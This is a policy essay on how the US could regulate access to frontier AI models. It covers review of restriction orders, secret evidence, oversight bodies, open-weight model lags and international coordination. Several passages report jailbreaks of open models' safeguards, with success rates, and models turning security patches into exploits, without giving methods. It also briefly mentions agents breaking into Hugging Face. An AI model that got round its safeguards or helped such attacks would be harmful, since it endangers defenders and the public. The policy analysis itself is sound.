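A regulator can publish its criteria before any case arises, as long as the test questions stay secret. Even export law allows something similar. Mayer Brown pointed to a holding category for newly controlled items, which Commerce could have used to tell every developer which technical features worried it. Published criteria also let outsiders ask whether similar models got similar treatment. Without published criteria, nobody could say in June whether the government had a good reason to restrict Anthropic's models but not GPT-5.5.

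When the regulator decides a case, it could write its reasons in three versions:

- **For the public:** the type of danger, how serious it is, what the regulator has restricted and what would end the restriction
- **For the company:** the method and the test records, so that its engineers can reproduce the problem and fix it
- **For readers with security clearance:** the intelligence behind the decision, including who might be trying to use the model

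Just Security suggested that Commerce publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it, and how likely other models were to have the same weakness. For Fable 5, that might have taken a single paragraph and would not have helped an attacker much. Commerce could have said that a tester had got past the safeguards against hacking, whether it had tried the same thing on rival models, and that the order would end once a second tester failed to repeat the result.

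Officials will be tempted to put anything embarrassing in the classified version of a decision. Someone outside the office that made the decision should therefore compare the two versions and certify that the public one is a fair summary. Judges already do something similar in criminal trials, where a 1980 law lets them approve an unclassified summary in place of secret evidence.

The secrecy should also have an end date. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A regulator could release most of the company's version 90 days after the developer fixed the problem, unless the regulator showed that attackers could still use the information. The regulator might have to wait much longer if the flaw was in a model whose weights were already public.

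### What a court could review

Most federal decisions come under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which would give a developer several grounds for a challenge:

- An agency must normally publish a draft of a general rule and take comments on it.
- When it denies a written application, it must briefly state why.
- Before it suspends or revokes a licence, it must normally describe the problem in writing and give the holder a chance to put it right. It may skip this step when public safety requires.
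- A court can set aside a final decision that is arbitrary, goes beyond the statute or ignores a required procedure.

If the regulator denied a hospital access to a model, the hospital could use the same law. But if a developer denied access after a private conversation with an official, the hospital would first have to prove that the government had made a decision.

Export controls are largely exempt from this law. A provision in GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense* excludes decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the sections on rulemaking, hearings and court review. PolicyRisk's *§4821 Administrative Procedure* shows that the exemption was still in force in April 2026. The exceptions concern penalties, so a company has a right to a hearing under the Act if it faces a fine for disobeying an export order, but not if it obeys the order.

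The list of exclusions does not include the freedom of information law, but a separate section of the export statute keeps licensing information confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. Complaints about this system go back at least to 1991, when the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure, adopted the recommendation *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings*.

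A company can still bring two kinds of claim despite the exemption. It can argue that an order violates the Constitution, because courts will not read a statute to bar such claims unless Congress has said so very clearly. It can also argue that officials acted wholly outside their powers, but in 2025 the Supreme Court compared that argument to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football that rarely succeeds.

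The customer with Canadian staff that sued over the June order, a legal software company called Legion LegalTech, tried both routes. Its complaint, filed on 23 June, described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A week later Commerce lifted the controls, and Legion dropped the case. One of its lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said the question had been whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court has answered that question. Judges can sometimes rule on a short-lived order after it has ended if it is likely to be repeated, but someone has to keep paying for the lawsuit.

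Courts can test a national security claim when a case lasts long enough. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Judge Lin found that the supply-chain designation did not rest on a credible threat, as Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reported. She ruled almost six months after the formal designation, but had blocked the sanctions in the meantime. EFF estimated that they would otherwise have cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars.

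A statute on access to AI should therefore state that the ordinary law applies, and set a deadline of a week or two for a first hearing. Without that statement, officials may claim another exemption, for foreign affairs. In March 2025 the State Department declared that this exemption covers a very wide range of cross-border matters. Lawyers told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the courts would decide how far the exemption reaches, and that the declaration mattered most for laws that do not expressly allow court review.

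### A lawyer for the absent side

Visual Compliance (2020) quotes a rule that lets the Commerce Department give classified evidence to the judge in private, without the other side present, when a court reviews an export decision. The judge can check that the evidence exists, but hears only the government's explanation of it. Few judges could tell without help whether a jailbreak was a serious danger or an ordinary request to fix some code.

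The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves wiretaps and other secret surveillance, has relied on secret evidence since Congress created it in 1978. From 2006 it repeatedly authorised the National Security Agency to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. It first fully explained its legal reasons in August 2013, after Edward Snowden had leaked the programme to the press. In 2015 Congress told the court to name at least five outside experts who could get security clearance. When a case raises a new or significant legal question, the judge must normally appoint one of them to present arguments the court would not otherwise hear.

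Appointing an outside lawyer works less well than a normal defence. The judge can decide that an appointment isn't appropriate. The lawyer has no client, cannot appeal, and cannot ask the people under surveillance whether the government has its facts right. An AI court would have few enough cases to appoint a lawyer every time the government relied on secret evidence, and it should also appoint an engineer with security clearance who could rerun the test.

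A company also needs to see whatever evidence isn't classified. The president had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farms near a naval site. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to answer it. Anthropic could probably have made a similar argument in June, since it had a large business at stake, though an emergency might have justified giving it the evidence only after the order.

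Secret evidence may matter less than officials think. In January 2025, the Supreme Court found the public record sufficient to uphold the law on the sale of TikTok and did not consider the classified material that the government had submitted.

### Is a model speech?

Some opponents of licensing argue that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, rules it out. They say software is a form of expression, so requiring permission to release a model is like requiring permission to publish a book. Courts call this a prior restraint and are very suspicious of it.

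The best precedent for the argument is *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wrote an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. A district court held in 1996 that the program was speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed about source code, which people can read, but did not extend that protection to object code, which only instructs a machine. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never issued another, so the panel's ruling is not binding.

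Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. That seems right, because nobody can read billions of numbers and learn an idea from them. They also think it probably protects text that people write with a model, although the model has no speech rights of its own. A customer who loses access therefore has a free-speech argument that doesn't depend on whether the weights are protected.

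Their main reply is that not every prior restraint is unconstitutional. They distinguish "classic" restraints, such as an order classifying a research paper, from "administrative" ones, such as a licensing scheme. The government can defend a classic restraint only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, but an administrative one is much easier to defend if it has proper safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case on film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and carry the burden of proof, and a court to review the decision promptly. The *Bernstein* panel found that the encryption rules failed this kind of test, partly because applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

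The First Amendment is thus a good argument against secret licensing, but a weak one against licensing in general. An access regulator with published criteria, short deadlines and quick appeals would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. An export letter with no stated standard and little court review is much more vulnerable to one. The argument would also be stronger against a ban on publishing weights than against limits on a hosted service, because the ban would stop the developer from publishing something.

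A company punished for criticising the government can bring a separate claim for retaliation. This claim requires the criticism to be speech, whether or not the company's model is. The protection is valuable, but a secret decision hides the evidence of motive that the company needs to prove its claim.

### Who may read the classified version?

Elected legislators are the obvious people to review secret evidence on the public's behalf. Under the export statute, either the chair or the most senior minority member of a relevant committee can request confidential export information, so the minority party doesn't need the majority's agreement. The president must also notify one Senate and one House committee before amending the export regulations, according to GovInfo's text. But a letter to one company does not amend the regulations, so Commerce could use one to withdraw a model worldwide without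 the committees being notified. A law on access to models should require notice for each order, as the FRONTIER Act does.

Members of Congress who learn something in a secret briefing cannot tell voters about it. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) urge the incoming Democratic majority not to repeat 2023, when Chuck Schumer conducted much of the Senate's work on AI in private. They are writing about how Congress makes policy, but committees could also apply the point to individual cases. Committees need a closed room to discuss how an attack works, but not to discuss the regulator's criteria, delays or number of refusals.

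An inspector general can go through an agency's files, whereas a committee usually sees what the agency brings to it. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap a former adviser to the Trump campaign, all of which the surveillance court had approved. The inspector general then compared 25 other applications with the FBI's own records and found apparent errors or unsupported facts in every one. An inspector general could check an AI regulator's reasons against its test records in the same way.

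Inspectors general are vulnerable to dismissal, however. President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. In September, a judge found that he had broken the law, which requires 30 days' notice and reasons, but did not reinstate them. The Government Accountability Office is safer because it works for Congress, and only Congress can remove its head. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes that the office audit a new AI security agency. Such audits take months, so they can reveal a pattern of favouritism but cannot stop a bad order.

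A standing watchdog might act faster. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five members, no more than three from one party, who can see classified counterterrorism programmes. In January 2014 it reported that the phone-records programme lacked a sound legal basis. It also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The board could publish those conclusions without exposing any source.

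The board did so only after the leak, though, and its ability to work depends on the president, who nominates its members and whose agencies it is supposed to watch. In January 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democrats, which left one member, Beth Williams, two short of a quorum. The board had also lacked a quorum from early 2017 until October 2018. Two of the dismissed members sued and won in May 2025, but the appeals court put that ruling on hold. Williams's term ended in January 2026, and the law lets members stay on only briefly unless the president has nominated someone for the seat. *Trump v. Slaughter* has since made such dismissals even harder to contest.

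An AI watchdog should keep working when vacancies leave it without a quorum. Congress could require that the staff then keep their access to the files and send their findings directly to congressional committees and the Government Accountability Office.

### Expiry dates and counts

R Street warned that an export order like the one in June gives any later administration a tool to use against any company it finds inconvenient. An expiry date limits that danger. Rasser would also let an order lapse if officials missed a deadline for justifying it.

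The whole statute can also have an expiry date. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in June 2015 largely because the provision behind it had just expired, and members who wanted to keep other powers had to negotiate. The expiry date gave them a reason to act on the evidence in the board's report. But if Congress failed to renew an AI law, there might be no regulator, and companies that disliked the regulator could lobby against renewal. It would be safer to put an expiry date on the power to refuse access and make the duty to report dangerous models permanent.

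Regular statistics cost little to publish and reveal no secrets, but the regulator has to count the right things. In 2017 the surveillance court refused outright 26 of the 1,614 applications it received, or 1.6%. It also refused parts of 50 and required changes to 391, which brought the share it refused or changed to 29%. A count of outright refusals alone would have suggested that the court approved almost everything as submitted. An AI regulator should report conditions, delays and withdrawn applications as well as grants and refusals. If a company drops a name from its list at an official's request, the regulator should count that as a refusal too.

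Breaking the figures down by type of applicant could expose favouritism. Suppose the regulator approves 90% of large companies and 75% of hospitals. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for that gap if there were 100 applicants of each type, but a plausible one if there were 20. Even a real gap could have an innocent cause, such as weaker security at the hospitals, so an auditor would use the figures to decide what to investigate. There are so few frontier developers that the figures would show almost nothing about how the regulator treats them.

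### What would have come out about Fable 5?

The table assumes that each instrument had been in force in June 2026, with a three-day deadline for publishing reasons and notifying Congress, and a 30-day limit on emergency orders.

| Instrument | What it would have revealed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Whether Fable 5 and its rivals met the test for restriction | Before the launch on 9 June |
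| Company's version of the reasons | The jailbreak method and the test records | 12 June, with the order |
| Public version | The type of danger and what would end the order | 15 June |
| Notice to committees | The classified evidence, and that no other agency had reviewed the controls | 15 June |
| Court with an outside lawyer | Whether the evidence justified excluding every foreigner | Late June at the earliest |
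| Expiry date | Fresh reasons, if Commerce wanted to continue | 12 July |
| Inspector general | Whether officials had treated Amazon's report like any other | Months later |
| Yearly count | How many orders there were, how long they lasted and whom they affected | Early 2027 |

Only the first four would certainly have helped while the models were off. Congress did not hear about the missing agency review until July.

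Rasser's own timetable has a gap like the one in the FRONTIER Act, because an order could end before officials had to explain it. After a 72-hour emergency review and a temporary order, officials would have 30 days to write a determination, but Commerce lifted its order after 18 days. The duty to explain should therefore continue after an order ends. Otherwise, officials could avoid it by settling with the company before the deadline.

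The order also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the few outside bodies that could have checked the government's claim. The institute was evaluating the models when it lost access, The Next Web reported. An emergency order should exempt independent testers unless they are the source of the risk.

### The government's own use

These checks all concern models that the government keeps from other people. In a piece for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh wrote about risky uses of models out of public view, but those may include the government's own uses. According to The Next Web, the administration had opposed wider civilian access to Mythos while the NSA kept using it. An agency could use such a model to break into foreign networks, or to search Americans' data on a scale that no human staff could manage.

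Few existing checks would apply to an agency's secret use of a model. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would not cover lawful federal use, and the privacy board's remit covers counterterrorism, so a programme to hack a rival state could escape both. The developer may not know about the programme, because it cannot normally see what an agency does with a model on a classified network.

Congress could require each agency to register its restricted models with the access regulator, stating each model's purpose, the number of users and the safeguards the agency has removed. The regulator could keep the details classified and publish a yearly count for each department. An inspector general with clearance would sample the logs, as the developer does for a hospital, and report misuse to the intelligence committees. The regulator should not be able to veto a military operation, because it has neither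 the knowledge nor the mandate to do so. But an agency that wants a model with its safeguards removed should have to name the official who approved it, so that the committees know whom to question.

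## Can it reach open-weight and foreign models?

A regulator can control access to a hosted model by requiring the host to keep logs, refuse requests and close accounts. When someone runs a downloaded copy on their own machines, the developer receives no requests to log or refuse and has no account to close.

The remaining safeguard is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests, and users may not need to undo it. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that its testers got round the occasional refusals of one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, by asking again. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques defeated the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, 64% to 100%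 of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's models, though the team works for Anthropic and so has an interest in that comparison. Government testers at AISI and CAISI also found, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), that the safeguards of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting attacks.

### How far behind are open models?

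Restricting a closed model protects people until an open model can do the same things. The latest measurement for hacking, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), compared the two models on three new simulated networks. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to approved users in June, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about five months later, in November. In October, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* found a slightly longer gap on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

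Open models are closer behind on general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and Ergo, Amazon's new model and the best American one with public weights, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, while CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April.

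| Measured by | When | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| AISI | 8 December 2026 | Hacking | About 5 months |

Some of the spread in the estimates comes from the tests. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Raschka counted only closed models that were publicly available, which leaves out the restricted models that matter most here. But AISI thought its July tests slightly underestimated what open models can do, because it had not tuned its setup for them. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, but for hacking, a regulator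 could reasonably plan on about five months and should not count on more.

The gap in ability also slightly overstates the protection, because open models can be very cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at list prices. An attacker with $1,000 could make about 12 attempts with Claude or 840 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's model is clearly weaker, but an attacker may need only one attempt to succeed.

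### What a few months are worth

If open models follow in five months, restricted access gives defenders five months at most, and they lose part of that to procedure and repairs. A government review delays the start, since open-weight developers keep working while officials test the closed model. Approving the users takes more time. A flaw that a hospital finds then does it no good until someone has written the repair and the hospital has installed it. Roughly,

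days for useful searching = gap − review − approval of users − repair and installation.

Suppose the review takes 30 days, approval 14, and repair and installation 90. Those steps use up 134 days.

| Gap | Days in which defenders can find flaws and still repair them in time |
|---|---|
| 4 months | None |
| 5 months | 16 |
| 6 months | 46 |
| 7 months | 76 |

The durations are invented, and companies repair the most serious flaws much faster than in 90 days. But under these assumptions, a one-month change in the gap can determine whether restriction does much good. Repairing flaws a day sooner also helps exactly as much as lengthening the gap by a day, and a regulator can do more about repairs. It could favour applicants who maintain widely used software.

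Anthropic presents its own restriction as a success. Fasano and colleagues write that Project Glasswing let defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived, less than six months after Mythos Preview. That figure doesn't measure how many were repaired. Repairs can also help attackers by showing them where the flaws were. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

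Restricting access could also lengthen the gap it depends on. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) says that Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to copy its models through distillation. If open-weight developers catch up partly in this way, keeping a model away from the general public slows them down. Nobody seems to have measured by how much.

These figures concern hacking, and AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities. Five months would probably help much less against biological weapons, because software updates can't protect people from them, and a new vaccine or national stockpile usually takes longer than that to prepare.

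### Duties on hosts and business users

Even when a regulator has no power over a foreign developer, it can regulate the businesses that offer the developer's model to customers. Thomas proposes that Congress prohibit cloud hosts, resellers and companies that deploy AI from offering a closed foreign model until the American regulator has certified the version they use. Foreign developers would have to follow rules they had no vote on, as foreign companies already do when they list their shares in New York.

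For open-weight models, the government supervisor would keep a registry:

1. The supervisor tests a model at public expense, so that a hundred companies do not each have to pay for the same tests.
2. If the model passes, it goes on the registry, and businesses may deploy it.
3. If it fails, someone can propose a remedy and pay for a second test.
4. Each business that deploys a registered model attests, under penalty, that it has not modified the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous.

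The attestation is harder to give honestly than it looks, because ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safeguards. A business should have to rerun a short set of safety tests after any substantial change. The registry also needs a threshold below which models are exempt. If only registered models could be deployed, as Thomas proposes, a small model that recognises plant diseases would have to wait for registration just as Kimi K3.1 Pro would.

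Thomas expects these rules to work better for businesses than for individuals, and no blocking technique will stop a determined person from obtaining a foreign model. A criminal gang will ignore the registry, but it still needs hardware to run the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, more than 12 data-centre chips can hold with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Many attackers would have to rent that much hardware, and a host that checked its customers' identities could turn some of them away or notice what they were doing.

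That obstacle is temporary too. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched frontier performance within a year. If that still holds, and open-weight models trail the frontier by about five months, checks by hosts could delay attackers without their own servers by up to seven months. They would not delay a foreign intelligence service or anyone who can rent from a host abroad.

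### Limits on computing power

Controlling the chips would let a regulator act before there are any weights to publish. ControlAI, a campaign group that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, proposes two relevant licences in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. A developer would need one to train a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A data centre capable of more than 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second would need the other, and would have to track its hardware and check who its customers were.

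The data-centre threshold is too low to match the training threshold. A data centre running at 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second would need more than three years to perform the 10<sup>25</sup> operations that define the training threshold. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips can run that fast, so the licence would cover many universities and ordinary companies. A limit ten times higher would still cover any single site that could finish such a training run in under 116 days.

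A more serious problem is that strong open models have needed surprisingly little computing. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and gives lower figures for DeepSeek and Zhipu models from about the same time. All of them are below ControlAI's threshold, and Kimi K2.5 used about a seventeenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Later models may have used more, but a threshold high enough to spare most researchers could still miss strong open models.

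Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. An American regulator could therefore oversee most of the world's capacity, but Chinese developers have built the leading open models with a small part of the rest.

### Before the weights are out

A regulator can restrict access to an open-weight model only before its weights are public. The White House's voluntary review exempts open models, but people familiar with the plan said these models might face review later if their abilities jumped, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). If a model were already public by then, the review could warn defenders but could not restrict anyone's access.

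There is often a short period when a model can be tested before its weights are published. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. British and American government testers examined it jointly and reported on 23 July. On average it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. It failed to gain full control of the target in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models succeeded in about 20. These results were mildly reassuring, but neither government could have stopped the publication if they had been alarming.

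A law could make this period longer for developers within its reach. A company that wanted to publish a model above the lowest tier would first have to offer it as a hosted service for, say, 90 days. During that time, the regulator would remove the safeguards, as an attacker would, and test the model without them. Defenders would have access throughout.

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous skills. Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's three networks. It might have done even better with the data, but the result suggests that general programming skill carries over to hacking, and that a regulator should test the finished model instead of relying on a description of its training.

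### The case for open weights

*Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) describes a July open letter in which these and other companies argued that such restrictions would undermine competition and push more users towards Chinese systems. The signatories have commercial interests, but Raschka's figures support part of their argument. If a regulator had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo in December, American users would have lost a model and almost nobody would have been protected, because attackers could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher.

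The regulator should therefore compare new weights with public models, as it would for a hosted model. Most American open models would then pass easily while Chinese ones are ahead. The comparison would matter if an American company wanted to publish the weights of a model like Mythos 5 before anyone else had released weights for a comparable one. One weakness is that each country can point to the other's last release to justify its own.

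Other defenders of open models care more about who holds power. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Its organisers own what they built and did not have to ask permission to build it. The June order strengthened this argument, because no official could have cut off a model on a customer's own machines.

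Open models also help defenders directly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, says this overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

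Both are probably right, but about different defenders. Hugging Face has skilled engineers who could set up a model in the middle of an attack, and most hospitals do not. That is a good reason to delay the publication of a few very capable models until slower defenders have had a chance to use them, but not to control the great majority of open models, which are nowhere near the frontier. A fixed delay also answers some of the worry about power, since the weights eventually become public. Washington has so far been more cautious about imposing restrictions. Mozilla notes that the government debated a ban and decided against it, and Zhou found that by mid-October it had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist. It relied instead on measures like bans on government purchases.

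### When the regulator is in another country

American allies want access to closed American models, and an American regulator could refuse it to all of them at once, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026. A British hospital that was refused access would have little chance of overturning the decision in American courts, and the British public has no vote in American elections.

**Mutual recognition.** Google's white paper proposes, as a long-term solution, that each country test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. This would spare developers from repeating the same review in many countries. But each government would have a reason to be lenient with its own companies, and if one mistakenly approved the publication of a model's weights, every country would be affected, including those that had not recognised the approval.

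Regulators can more safely accept each other's tests than each other's decisions. The United States and the European Union accept each other's inspections of drug factories, but each still decides which drugs to approve. AI regulators could do the same, and the joint test of Kimi K3 suggests that Britain and the United States could start soon. ControlAI would have each country turn its AI safety institute into an independent regulator, which would give other governments a counterpart. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) proposes three duties that any country could impose without waiting for a treaty: registering frontier models before deployment, reporting incidents by a fixed deadline, and undergoing independent audits that extend to companies' test environments.

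None of this would have kept the models available to foreign users in June. Allies need a promise about access to prevent a similar cutoff. Congress could exempt foreign users from any general restriction on foreigners if an allied regulator has vetted them, and require separate evidence before an order could include them. American arms export rules have had a similar exemption for approved users in Britain and Australia since 2024.

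**Seats for allies.** Allied governments would have more influence if they sat on the regulator itself, but the American plans offer little of this. Thomas rules out membership for foreign companies, partly because foreign nationals could not get clearance for the most sensitive tests, and does not propose seats for allied governments. Hassabis's standards body, which Axios described as a US-led global watchdog, comes closer, but the United States would still be in charge. Under the appointment rules in *Buckley*, a foreign government's appointee probably could not cast a binding vote in a federal agency.

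An advisory seat could still be useful. SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment instructions, is a Belgian company that banks worldwide depend on. Belgium's central bank leads its oversight, but the central banks of the other G10 countries take part, see the findings and press for changes. An American AI regulator could give a few allies a similar role. It would notify them of any order that would affect their citizens and let them object before it took effect. In an emergency, they could at least object the same day.

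In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most powerful AI. The new agency would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in June that he would welcome such an agency if member states agreed.

The real IAEA has less power than that. It does not license reactors and cannot close one. Its inspectors check that countries have not diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses, and its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. Uranium is also easier to count than model weights, because it is hard to make and cannot be copied. An AI agency could count chips and inspect large data centres in a similar way, but it could not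 find every copy of a model's weights. It would be best suited to checking an agreement between governments on very large training runs, and would be a poor choice for deciding whether a hospital may use a model.

Negotiating an international agency for AI would also take time. President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in December 1953, and it began in July 1957. If an AI agency took as long, open models would close a five-month gap about eight times at the current pace.

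States have agreed to much less so far. At Bletchley Park in 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The signatories committed only to identify risks together and build their own policies, although ControlAI describes the declaration as an agreement to intervene in dangerous development. In Seoul the next year, governments backed a network of AI safety institutes and promised to work out which risks would be unacceptable. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI, which can assess evidence but cannot inspect laboratories. None of these agreements gives countries a right to test each other's models, or gives their citizens a right to use them.

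## How would it be set up?

A president could begin to build an access regulator within weeks because the first steps bind almost nobody, but only Congress can give it a general power to refuse access. The likely order is an agreement among the companies, an executive order, a temporary body that tests models, a statute, the first appointments, rules, and finally a date from which developers and users need permission.

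### What a president can do without Congress

The United States already has a voluntary accord, which six AI firms signed at the White House on 29 September (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The firms promised four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by their boards (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as the firms pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. By early November the administration had not said how it would check compliance. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, which would need a statutory basis.

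An executive order can direct federal agencies, for example to set up a testing unit, move staff into it, and make a safety test a condition of selling to the government. It can impose duties on private companies only where a statute already allows it. Bullock (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, ranked the available statutes by how useful they were likely to be. The most promising were the Defense Production Act, the export control rules, the emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding, and the FTC's consumer protection powers.

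Each of these tools does only part of the job. Funding conditions work only on companies that want the money. The FTC might be able to act against a company that advertised audits and never carried them out, which would make the September accord slightly more enforceable, but it could not act against a company that had made no promises. Export controls can stop a model immediately, but with the drawbacks seen in June.

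CAISI is the obvious temporary body, but it is in poor shape. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The administration had also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, although most proposals still use the old name. Two former officials said its leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more money and attention, but the arrangement also makes it easier for the White House to soften the centre's findings.

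### Starting under the Defense Production Act

Thomas wants a statute for his self-regulatory organisation, but would first set up a temporary arrangement he calls "scaffolding". The president would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising industry, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among AI developers. The developers would form a provisional version of the organisation, write testing guidelines and send them to CAISI for approval. The government would then buy AI only from companies that followed the approved standards. Developers that joined early would help to set norms that Congress might later make compulsory.

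The attraction of the Act is a section that gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under such an agreement. Without it, five rivals that agreed to delay a release could face a lawsuit. The conditions are strict:

1. The president must find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence.
2. A federal official chairs the companies' meetings and keeps a record of them.
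3. The attorney general must find in writing that no less anticompetitive arrangement would do the job.
4. The agreement lapses after five years unless the government renews it.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this section in 2020 for companies that made and distributed medical supplies. It held a public meeting in May and had an agreement in force in August, so a similar agreement for AI might take about three months.

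The provisional body would probably have an industry trade group at its core. In April, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) suggested the Frontier Model Forum, to which every major laboratory except Elon Musk's xAI then belonged. Such gaps in membership would limit the arrangement, because a developer outside the agreement would lose only federal contracts and could release whatever the members held back. The arrangement would also depend heavily on the president, who has to approve the agreement and controls both the purchasing rules and the official who chairs the body. It would be a reasonable way to write common tests, but it would be poorly suited to deciding which hospital gets a model.

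Thomas would build the new supervisor from part of CAISI and keep it in the Commerce Department. CAISI's work on standards, its foreign contacts and its assessments of foreign models would stay in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not regulate anyone. In April he had wanted a new agency, partly to leave CAISI's existing work alone. By July he thought a new independent agency would be the hardest option to get through Congress and could take years to set up.

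It makes sense to keep standards separate from enforcement, but the same engineers should run the same tests on American and foreign models. A regulator has to compare American models with downloadable ones, and the leading downloadable ones are Chinese.

### Build first, or regulate first?

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that the government spend heavily on building the ability to regulate AI, but put off most regulation until the need for it is clear. The proposal rests on four premises. AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and might do so within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do. AI has enough military value that it will need some government oversight. The capacity to provide that oversight takes years to build.

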